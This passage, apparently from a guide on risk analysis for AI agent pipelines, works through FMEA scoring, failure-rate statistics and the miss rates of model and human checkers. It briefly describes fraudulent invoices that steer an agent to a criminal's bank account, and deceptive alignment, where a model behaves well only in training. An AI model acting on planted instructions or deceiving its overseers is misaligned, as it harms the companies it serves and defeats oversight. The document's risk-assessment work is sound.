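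If staff stopped reading the accounting software's list of double payments, the 60 double payments a year in row D would go undetected and cost $24,000, more than is lost to criminals. This is a better argument for the payment key than the $120 a year it could save now.

After the company adds its account check, row C's expected loss and action priority depend on how detection is rescored. With the optimistic detection score of 3, the expected loss falls to $600 and the action priority to low. Under the more cautious assumption that the check still misses a fifth of the thefts that used to get through, the loss is $3,600 and the priority is medium. That is twice the loss in row A or row B, yet row C's cautious RPN of 135 ranks it below both.

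Expected loss also has weaknesses. A $500,000 theft once in 50 years averages $10,000 a year, but a small company might not survive it. Hospitals would also have to put a price on injuries. For such harms, the military practice of counting failures within each severity category is more suitable because it doesn't require anyone to decide how many minor injuries equal a death.

### Whether another team would give the same scores

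All of these methods depend on scores or estimates that somebody has to supply. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, had two teams separately analyze how hospital staff use two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams came from two teaching hospitals run by the same English public health organization. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, reports the results:

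| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of all RPNs | 1,165 | 4,518 | – |

The teams also disagreed about which five failures were the most important.

The fourfold difference in the totals is less serious than it looks, because multiplying three scores magnifies a team's general tendency to score high or low. A team that gives a 5 wherever another gives a 3 gets RPNs of 125 instead of 27, but if it did so in every row, both teams would still rank the failures in the same order. The disagreement over the top five is more serious, but a better formula could not have prevented it, because about two thirds of each team's failures were missing from the other team's list.

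AAPM accepts in its guide that two groups may produce different analyses, because every department works differently. That may explain some of the gap between the two hospitals, but it does not help a manager decide where to spend money. In a later editorial that Westgard quotes, the same three researchers wrote that a healthcare FMEA takes an average of 96 hours of staff time, and warned that its numbers give "an unwarranted impression of objectivity and precision".

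Members of one team disagree too. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found considerable variation between individual scores, and showed that different ways of combining them can produce different priorities. They recommend settling the scores by discussion, but the Ontario physicists still disagreed about detection after discussing it, although they came closer together on severity and occurrence.

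The invoice team can settle such disagreements more easily if it asks for counts before assigning ranks. When one person gives the buyers' lists a detection score of 9 and another gives them a 6, neither can show that the other is wrong. But if one estimates that buyers overlook one split invoice in five and the other says one in twenty, the team can count how many of last year's split invoices the buyers stopped.

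## Can the probability of a model failure be estimated?

The company can count last year's split invoices because it kept them. To predict how often a model will fail next month, the team also needs enough cases for a reliable estimate and a reason to expect that next month's work will be similar. It has both for misread amounts. Very rare failures provide too few cases, and the team has no reason to expect next month's attacks to resemble past ones.

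### What the probability refers to

A failure rate belongs to a model doing particular work under particular conditions. Let *q*(*x*) be the share of input *x* in the operational profile, and *f*(*x*) the chance that a single run on *x* fails. The failure rate is then

*P* = Σₓ *q*(*x*) · *f*(*x*)

The input includes everything the agent encounters during the run, such as the current state of the order database. In most conventional software, *f*(*x*) is either 0 or 1, because the program does the same thing whenever it gets the same input. All the randomness then comes from which inputs arrive. With a language model, *f*(*x*) can be any value between 0 and 1.

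Suppose the agent always misreads invoices from the supplier with the odd layout, which make up 1.5% of the total. Then *f*(*x*) is 1 for those invoices and 0 for the rest. If the agent instead has a 1.5% chance of misreading any invoice, *f*(*x*) is 0.015 throughout. *P* is the same in both cases. If the team tests 100 invoices ten times each, there is a 22% chance that none of them has the odd layout, in which case none of the 1,000 runs would reveal the layout failure. A thousand different invoices, run once each, would almost certainly include some with that layout. Testing new invoices therefore improves the estimate of the failure rate much more than repeating runs on the same ones.

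The rate can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose the agent misreads 10% of German invoices and 0.1% of all others. If 2% of the invoices are German, the overall rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%, which is O = 6 on the TG-100 scale. If the company takes on new suppliers and the German share rises to 10%, the rate becomes 1.1% and O rises to 8.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about conventional software. An operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, so test cases have to be statistically representative of actual use. They knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. The invoice team can convert its figure only because it knows which kind of invoice causes the failures and how common that kind is.

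### Frequent failures

To measure the rate in row A, the team draws 1,000 invoices at random from recent months, runs the extraction agent on each, and has a clerk compare the recorded amounts with the invoices. If the clerk finds three errors, the best estimate is 0.3%, but another sample of 1,000 could easily have contained one error or six.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For three errors in 1,000, it runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%, which means between 3 and 44 misread amounts a month at 5,000 invoices a month. If the true error rate were at the upper end, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer errors in the sample. If it were at the lower end, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more.

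On the TG-100 scale, O could be from about 4 to 7. Row A has S = 6 and D = 6, so its RPN could be from 144 to 252. The team therefore can't tell from this test whether row A belongs above the split invoices (216) or below the superseded orders (168). If the team checked 10,000 invoices and found 30 errors, the interval would narrow to between 0.20% and 0.43%, and O would be 6 across that whole range. The pipeline processes 10,000 invoices in two months, so a determined company could do this.

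The calculation assumes that errors occur independently. If all three wrong amounts came from one supplier, the test has found one problem, and the interval is too narrow. Pan and colleagues found such clustering in California's 2017 to 2019 self-driving test reports, which record every time a car left autonomous mode. After adjusting for mileage, the variance of the monthly counts was about two times what independent events would produce for Waymo and three times for Pony AI, so the margins of error should be about 1.4 and 1.7 times as wide.

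### Errors in a medical AI system

*Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm* (Temple and Rowbottom, 2024) reports a count of failures in hospital software that outlines organs on head and neck scans so that radiotherapy can avoid them. Temple and Rowbottom first compared the software's outlines with carefully checked manual ones for 50 patients, scoring their overlap on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They defined a gross failure as an overlap more than three standard deviations below the average for that organ. They then ran the software on 500 more patients and looked at four organs in each.

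| Organ | Gross failures in 500 | Rate | 95% interval | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | 2 | 0.4% | 0.05–1.4% | 3–8 |
| Jawbone | 11 | 2.2% | 1.1–3.9% | 8–9 |
| Left salivary gland | 7 | 1.4% | 0.6–2.9% | 7–9 |
| Right salivary gland | 4 | 0.8% | 0.2–2.0% | 6–9 |

The intervals and scores are our calculations from the published counts. Even with 500 patients, the brainstem's occurrence score is very uncertain. Overall, 24 of 2,000 outlines failed (1.2%). If no patient had more than one failure, 4.8% of patients were affected, so the score also depends on whether a clinic counts outlines or patients.

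The software in the study originally appeared to fail 44 times, but an expert judged that the manual outline was at fault in 20 of those cases. A company that assumed its reference answers were correct would have nearly doubled its estimate of the failure rate. The study also defined failure more strictly for some body parts than for others. An overlap of 0.84 counted as a gross failure for the jawbone, while 0.52 was a pass for the right salivary gland, which may partly explain the jawbone's higher failure rate.

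Most of the failures had a visible cause. The outlines failed for fifteen patients because of unusual anatomy, such as a metal plate from earlier surgery, for four because dental work had distorted the scan, and for three because of the patient's position. Two failures were unexplained. Knowing the causes is useful for a worksheet, because a clinic that treats many patients after surgery should expect a higher failure rate than the study's.

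### Running agents more than once

The outlining software makes one prediction per scan. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents that take many steps. They ran 15 models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest, five times each on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so most of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on the servers.

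Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five on every task has a consistency of 0.36. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a consistency of 1. Both are right 80% of the time, but a company could learn to keep the second agent away from the tasks it can't do.

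Consistency was modest for every model, and newer models were not reliably more consistent. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Some models also did noticeably worse when given reworded instructions with the same meaning, although most handled simulated tool faults well. A failure rate measured with one fixed wording may therefore apply only to that wording.

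Benchmarks like these are too small to supply occurrence scores. The customer service benchmark had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. An agent that completed all 26 could still have a failure rate of 11%, which is well within the range for O = 10. Running each task five times doesn't solve this, because the runs still cover only 26 tasks.

### When a test finds no failures

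Suppose the team tests *n* invoices and finds nothing wrong. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, a team with 300 clean runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the team needs about 3 million clean runs. For an occurrence rating of O = 1 on the TG-100 scale (0.01%), it needs 30,000 clean runs, or six months of invoices. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000 runs.

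The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a small model trained to write code that compares two secrets without leaking information through its running time. In 2,000 runs, neither the original model nor the trained one typically failed, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. Showing that it had took a few hundred thousand runs. The paper also cites an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no case of one unwanted behavior in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the behavior could still occur in one run out of 900.

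### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to software in aircraft and other life-critical systems. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

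Engineers had hoped to avoid this with reliability growth models. They would test a program, repair each fault as they found it, and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take 340,000 years.

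Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing and repair improve a program more slowly over time because frequent faults show up early. The faults that remain are rare, so repairing one makes little difference. In tests of a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures, and after 130 it was 70 times. In another set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to run the program for a long time again before they can trust it.

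The researchers did not consider the aviation requirement excessive. At one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, would help, but not enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

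Most agentic pipelines need only modest reliability. It is feasible, for example, for a payments team to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 invoices. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a billion-hour requirement covers an enormous number of inputs. For a system that received one input a day and took a tenth of a second to test on each, testing to the same standard would take 1.3 years.

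The invoice pipeline is such a system. If one test takes a minute and the company runs 100 at a time, 3 million tests take three weeks. Knowing the right answers is harder, as Butler and Finelli also warn. A clerk would need 50,000 hours to check the invoices at one per minute. The company could generate artificial invoices with known amounts, but those would probably lack the strange layouts and coffee stains that cause trouble in real ones.

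### Methods for estimating rare failures

Researchers have tried to measure rare failures of language models with far fewer runs than testing random inputs would take. Many of their methods use importance sampling, which makes the failure more common in the test and then adjusts the estimate to compensate. Suppose one input in a million causes a failure. If researchers make those inputs 100,000 times as common in the test, one test in ten fails. They then divide that rate by 100,000 to recover the original rate of one in a million. This takes only a few dozen tests.

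In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways to estimate how often random input text would make a very small model, with one, two or four layers, choose a particular next word or word fragment. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton established them with more than 4 billion runs per model and type of text, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity did worse, but still better than ordinary sampling.

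Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that use a model's internals. They compare the problem to a cryptographic hash function, where nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function as random.

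In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the randomness in a model's answers to a single input. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. The researchers estimated the small probability of a harmful answer by sampling from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then correcting for the alteration. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting harmful answers directly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

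They also found that a harmless change of wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it was below one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst of 25 rewordings. An accurate estimate for one input may therefore be a poor guide to risk across the operational profile, so the researchers estimate the risk for many inputs and predict the worst case among new ones.

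Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic made a similar forecast in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measured the probability *p*, however small, that each test query would produce an unwanted answer. They took the ten highest values, converted each to −log(−log *p*), and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extended the line to predict the highest *p* in a much larger set of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

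An occurrence score depends more on the total number of failures than on the worst query. Forecasts of the chance that at least one of many queries would produce a specific harmful answer were less accurate, and were typically off by about a factor of 20 even when based on 1,000 test queries. An error of that size is more than four points on the TG-100 scale.

Reichherzer and colleagues got closer. Their method needs two versions of a model, one from before it was trained against a failure and one from after. It works out how the training changed the model's token probabilities, then reverses that change and pushes further in the same direction until the failure is common. The researchers then label about 1,000 runs and use the token probabilities of the failed ones to extrapolate back to the original rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting,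 for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. An error of a factor of three changes O by one or two points.

Among the exceptions, one estimate was eight times too low and another was five times too high. Importance sampling on the same runs produced one result that was nearly 80 times too low, because the altered model had failed in different ways from the original. An analyst would not have known this without the direct count that the method is supposed to replace.

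In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not an altered one. They use the model's internal activity to choose which partial answers to continue, favoring those that seem likely to end in the rare failure.

These methods are promising for companies that develop models. A company that uses a model through an API usually can't see its weights or full token probabilities, and most of the methods need one or the other. Wu and Hilton, Jones et al., Angell et al. and Reichherzer et al. tested their methods on single words, short answers or short pieces of code, so the methods may not be as accurate for an agent that makes 40 tool calls.

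### Testing the trigger instead

A company without access to the model can still make a failure more common in its tests if it knows what triggers the failure. The double payments in row D start with a timeout, and the company has about 25 timeouts a month. The team can force 300 timeouts in a test copy of the payment system instead of waiting a year for them. If 60 lead to a second payment, the rate is 20% of timeouts, with an interval from about 16% to 25%. At 25 timeouts a month, that means four to six second payments.

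The approach is even more useful for checking the remedy. After adding the payment key, the team gave row D an occurrence score of 1, which allows one second payment every two months. Testing that score on ordinary invoices would take 30,000 of them. But if the team forces 300 timeouts and sees no second payment, the rule of three limits the rate to 1% of timeouts, or one second payment every four months, which supports the score.

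The forced timeouts need the same proportions of lost replies and delayed requests as the real ones, because delayed requests cause far more duplicates than lost replies do. The test would also miss any double payment not caused by a timeout.

### Failures without a stable rate

All of these calculations assume that the future will resemble the test. In row C, that depends on what criminals send. The team assumed ten fraudulent invoices a month and guessed that the agent obeys a quarter of them. It could test the second figure with 300 fraudulent invoices of its own, but the result might not hold for wordings outside the test. If one criminal finds a wording that works 90% of the time and sends 50 invoices in a month, the agent will record the wrong account about 45 times instead of two or three, and O will rise from 3 to 7.

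*SCARCE* (2026) presents a method for estimating how often a language model will violate its safety policy when a given fraction of its users are hostile. Whoever uses the method has to assume that fraction, because it can't be measured by testing the model. A company can still use the method to estimate how often violations would occur if attacks became ten times as common.

Model updates limit how long a test can run. If the provider replaces the model every few months, a team that needs six months of clean invoices to justify a low score may never finish. The team should keep its test invoices and their correct answers so it can repeat the test in a day.

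Incident reports don't supply rates either, because they rarely include a denominator. If a public database lists five agents that deleted a company's files, the rate could be one in 1,000 runs or one in 100 million, depending on how many agents were running and how many such incidents nobody reported. Pan and colleagues use such reports to learn about causes but decline to calculate rates from them. They recommend that registries publish the number of systems in use and their hours of work or tool calls. California's reports on self-driving cars are useful because they include mileage.

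Some worksheets also contain rows for failures that nobody has seen in the system. One is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for signs of whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. An analyst may describe the probability as "low but non-zero", which could mean one in 100 or one in a billion. If S and D are both 10, the RPN is 100 with O = 1 and 400 with O = 4, so the row's rank depends on an O score that no data support.

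The occurrence scale is made for failures that happen independently at some rate. If each run has an independent 1% chance of failure, the invoice company should expect 50 failures a month. A 1% chance that the model is deceptive is a different kind of probability, and a better estimate of it would not make it fit the scale. The company will most likely never see a failure caused by deception, but if the model is deceptive, every copy of it may fail in the same circumstances.

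Wu and Hilton suggest how rare-event methods could eventually help. Researchers would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least some small probability to anything the model could meet in use, then estimate whether the model would do something catastrophic on any of them. They would need to define a catastrophe strictly enough that the model could not cause one by accident. Wu and Hilton's experiments with single words are far from this.

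### Asking experts

When a team has no failures to count, it can ask experts to estimate the probability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) favor a structured version of this in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Analysts set out the steps that lead from a hazard to harm, and experts estimate how likely each step is. The experts should be calibrated, so that events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. They also state how uncertain they are, and the analysts revise the estimates as test results come in and incidents occur.

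Supporters of estimating probabilities argue mainly that people have to make decisions anyway. A list of scenarios without likelihoods doesn't help anybody choose between two precautions, and the test scores that AI companies publish measure what a model can do, which is only one input to an estimate of harm. Critics can also challenge an explicit estimate, for example by asking an expert why the chance of a step is 30% and not 3%.

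Expert estimates of failure probability are open to doubt. Analysts can check an expert's calibration only on questions with known answers. An expert who does well on last year's software outages may be bad at judging an event that has never happened, and nobody will find out for a long time. Experts may also agree only because they have read the same papers. Errors also multiply across steps, so if the estimates for three successive steps are each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 27.

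Expert guesses can be far off even for ordinary failures. Temple and Rowbottom counted a failure rate of 1.2% in a real product, which is 24 times the rate of one in 2,000 that Mercolli and colleagues assumed for their imaginary model. The two systems do different jobs, so this doesn't prove the guess wrong, but it suggests that a lot can depend on a guess.

Elicitation makes the most sense when the company can soon check the answer. The clerk's estimate of two or three split invoices a month is a good provisional score because the company can check it against the next quarter's records. For deceptive alignment, experts can usefully explain what evidence would worry them and which safeguards would still work, but their probability estimates should not go into the same ranking as counted failures.

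### Standards that manage without a probability

Touzet and colleagues found that all five fields they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for the worst events. Some safety standards do not use failure probabilities for software at all.

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's 2012 system safety standard, treats software differently from hardware because historical data can't supply a failure probability for newly written software. It grades each software function by how much control the function has. The grade is highest if nothing can intervene in time to prevent an accident, and lower if an independent safeguard has time to act or a person has to complete the command. Software that only gives people information ranks lower still. The standard combines this grade with the severity of the possible accident to determine how thoroughly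 engineers must analyze and test the software.

The invoice pipeline would get different grades for different payments because the agents have less control over large payments, which a person has to approve, than over small ones. A company can work this out from the process map without knowing how often the model fails. The analysis required for each grade is harder to apply to a language model. At the highest level, engineers have to examine the design and the code, but nobody wrote the model's behavior line by line, so inspecting the surrounding software covers only part of the risk.

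The original 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability for any software failure that could lead to a hazard. The software's safety class then depended on the worst injury that could result, from none (class A) to death or serious injury (class C). A hardware safeguard could lower the class.

In an FMEA worksheet, this amounts to giving every model failure O = 10. Before the company added its account check, row C would have had an RPN of 9 × 10 × 8 = 720, and row A 6 × 10 × 6 = 360. The ranking then depends only on the failure's severity and how likely the safeguards are to miss it. This is a sensible way to decide whether a payment tool needs a hard limit, but it doesn't help decide which of two frequent errors to fix first, because an agent that misreads 0.3% of invoices and one that misreads 5% get the same occurrence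 score.

### Which rows can carry a measured score

The five rows of the invoice worksheet, and two that it lacks, need different treatment.

| Kind of failure | Example | What to enter for occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, on ordinary inputs | Misread amount (A); superseded order (B) | Rate from a random sample, with its interval |
| Follows a known trigger | Second payment after a timeout (D) | Frequency of the trigger × failure rate in forced tests |
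| Caused by people's habits | Split invoice (E) | Count from past records |
| Never seen in testing | Agent pays a supplier that doesn't exist | Upper limit from the rule of three |
| Depends on an attacker | Criminal's bank account (C) | Test results for known attacks, with an assumed number of attempts |
| Depends on a hidden property of the model | Deceptive alignment | No score; assume that it happens |

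A measured score should come with the date, the model version, the number of cases and how the team chose them. A successor can check and update an entry such as "O = 6, from 30 errors in 10,000 random invoices". A score based on an upper limit should be labelled as such. For example, after one month without a payment to an invented supplier, the limit is 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%, which supports a score of about 4. Without that label, a later reader could easily mistake the 4 for evidence that the failure happens several times a month.

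For the rows that depend on an attacker or on a hidden property of the model, the team should rank the safeguards instead of the failure. It can ask how much money an agent could move before anyone noticed if the agent always followed a criminal's instructions or began to act against the company. A payment tool that rejects unknown bank accounts and stops at a daily total reduces the possible loss in both cases, and the team can test those two controls directly.

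## Can detection be scored when the checker is a person or another model?

A payment tool's limits are easy to test because the software either blocks a payment or lets it through. A person or model reviewing payments catches some errors and misses others, so the team has to measure how often each happens. The detection score (D) is then the share of failures that get past every existing check.

### A test with planted errors

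For row A, the team takes 200 invoices that the extraction agent read correctly and, in a test copy of the pipeline, changes the amounts to imitate the agent's mistakes with German number formats. The team changes all the figures on an invoice the same way and uses only invoices for part deliveries, so the checker model is the only safeguard that could catch the errors.

The checker misses 50 of the 200 errors, a miss rate of 25% with a 95% interval of about 19% to 32%. The team had guessed 5%, or D = 6, but the measured rate gives D = 10. With the measured occurrence score of 6, row A's RPN is 6 × 6 × 10 = 360, twice the original 180 and the highest on the worksheet. At an error rate of 0.3%, the company would make 45 wrong payments a year, at a cost of $13,500, instead of the six it expected.

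This could be too pessimistic, because the validation rule and the order comparison may stop many real misreadings before the checker sees them. If they stop four out of five, the checker misses a quarter of the rest, so only 5% get through and the original guess was right. The team can find out by counting how many of the agent's real errors those two safeguards stopped. Until then, it should enter the 10.

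The team should also run the same 200 invoices unaltered. Suppose the checker wrongly holds six of them, or 3%. In a normal month it would then hold about 150 correct invoices along with 11 misread ones, and a clerk who releases that many correct invoices may start releasing the misread ones too.

### How often model checkers miss errors

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports a similar test on medical agents that look up laboratory results and order drugs in a simulated hospital records system. Ghafouri started with 193 correct trajectories and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error. Six open-weight models then judged the correct and the faulty trajectories separately. They caught 71% to 96% of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of the correct trajectories. The model that caught the most errors also raised the most false alarms.

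The type of error mattered even more than the choice of model. This table gives the closest detection scores on the TG-100 scale.

| Planted error | Missed by the judges, on average | D | Missed by a rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 1% | 4 | 70% |
| Wrong patient | 2% | 5 | 0% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 5% | 6 | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 5% | 6 | 0% |
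| Dose ten times too high or too low | 7% | 6 | 0% |
| Action reported as done but never taken | 20% | 9 | 0% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 22% | 10 | 0% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 51% | 10 | 30% |

A team therefore can't give a checker model the same detection score in every row. The last error is the most like a misread invoice amount, and the judges missed it about half the time. Of 40 sampled "safe" verdicts, nine had explanations that mentioned the contradiction between the reported value and the record. A checker that reports a mismatch but still approves the payment has not detected the error in the FMEA sense, so the software should hold the payment whenever the checker reports a mismatch.

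Rules and models also missed different errors. Together, the rule-based checker and a majority vote of the judges caught 97% of the errors. Ghafouri wrote both the errors and the checker's rules, which partly explains the checker's perfect scores, but simple rules are easy enough to add that they are still worth including.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they could not tell correct trajectories from faulty ones and flagged 56% of the correct ones. They did much better when they also saw the agent's actions and the data the records system returned. Adding the agent's reasoning reduced their detection of misreported values by 18 percentage points.

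Ghafouri measures a judge by the difference

Δ = P(flag | faulty trajectory) − P(flag | correct trajectory)

If an error leaves everything the judge sees unchanged, the two probabilities are equal and Δ is zero, however good the model is. This is a serious problem for row B, where the checker sees only the superseded order. The checker probably misses nearly all of these errors, not the 10% the team guessed. That would mean D = 10, an RPN of 240 and up to 60 wrong payments a year, costing $18,000. Row B would then cost more than row A despite its lower RPN, because both rows would score D = 10 even though their miss rates differ. The remedy is for the checker itself to fetch the current order from the purchasing system.

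Models are particularly bad at noticing omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight designs of model judge on medical consultation notes. Given a correct note and a copy with an added or altered statement, the judges scored the faulty copy lower in 79% to 94% of cases (counting ties as half). When the copy instead left out a fact, they scored it lower in only 50% to 63% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

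Changing the wording of the instructions did not solve this. It helped to have a model first list the facts in the conversation and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 25% of the omissions with 3% false alarms, and another caught 37% with 6%. An invoice checker could do the same by listing every statement on the invoice, such as "half paid in advance", and looking for each in the agent's record. Even with this method, the judges missed most of the omissions, so D would still be 10.

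### Planted errors and real ones

A miss rate measured on planted errors applies to real errors only if the two are equally hard to notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), human experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the altered ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. AI reviewers of scientific papers also generally find more errors when the errors are more blatant, according to *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). A team can therefore raise or lower its detection score by changing the size of the errors it plants.

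A model's own errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that they may not resemble the human errors that reviewers know, and that training on human feedback rewards output that looks correct to people. A checker built on the same model may also share the agent's blind spots. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) measured the difference for software that turns questions into database queries. Checks by a model judge held back 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but the full set of checks held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model produced by itself. The checks also held back about a third or more of the correct answers used for comparison, so the 43.7% is weak evidence that they can tell wrong answers from correct ones.

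Real errors can be easier to catch too. Fox and colleagues' best ordinary judge caught 8% of planted omissions. On real notes from three commercial products, it flagged 30% of those with a confirmed omission, while false alarms rose only from 6.5% to 9.8%. A real note often has several problems, which gives a judge more chances to flag it, whereas each planted note lacked one fact. The planted test is the better comparison for an invoice with a single wrong amount.

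The invoice team can reduce the uncertainty by collecting misreadings its clerk found in ordinary invoices and giving them to the checker. Thirty of these would be too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. But if the checker misses 20 of them after missing only a quarter of the planted errors, the planted errors were too easy. The team can then make new ones that more closely resemble the real errors.

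### How often people miss errors

People also miss a lot, though many companies rely on human approval to make up for a weak model. The table includes the *EduPanel* result, three studies of human reviewers that Fox and colleagues collected, and two trials of scientific peer review that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes.

| Reviewers | Task | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Education experts | Find wrong AI ratings of teaching videos | 44%, with 10% false alarms |
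| Physicians | Find planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients | About 25% to 33% |
| Clinicians | Find omissions, with the source document at hand | 50% |
| 12 radiologists | Find missing words | 62% on average, from 42% to 92% |
| 203 peer reviewers | Find ten major errors in a paper | About a third |
| 522 peer reviewers | Find nine major errors in a paper | 29% |

On the TG-100 scale, every one of these averages is a 10. The peer reviewers were not checking AI output, so trust in machines is not the only problem. Review can work much better when the task is narrower. A review of software that writes clinical notes, *For the record*, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. About one in eight errors remained, which is a D of 7 or 8.

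A person who reviews an AI system's proposal may also do worse at the task than the same person working alone, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

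The AI product was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures may not hold in a clinic. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did a task from their own work. Many of the studies that did find it used paid online participants with little reason to care about the result. An accounts clerk has more reason to care, but also has other invoices to process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

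These findings suggest changing the approval step for invoices above $10,000. The software could ask the clerk to type the amount from the original invoice and then compare it with the agent's amount, instead of showing the agent's amount with a button to approve it. The clerk can't be swayed by an amount they haven't seen, and approving without looking is no longer the easiest option.

The team can test its clerks with planted errors, as it tested the checker, as long as the software keeps the false payments from leaving the company. The clerks should know that they will be tested but not when, since anyone expecting a test will read more carefully. As with models, the team should count the payments that a clerk stops. The experts in the *EduPanel* study often disagreed with a wrong AI rating but rarely changed their own rating afterwards.

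### Why a better agent can get a worse detection score

People also adjust their checking to how often they expect to find something. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this with a formula from search theory. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − exp(−*V* / *κ*)

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one. Suppose a share *q* of drafts contains an error, an error that gets through costs *c* minutes of work later, and fixing one in time costs *R* minutes. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute, which happens when

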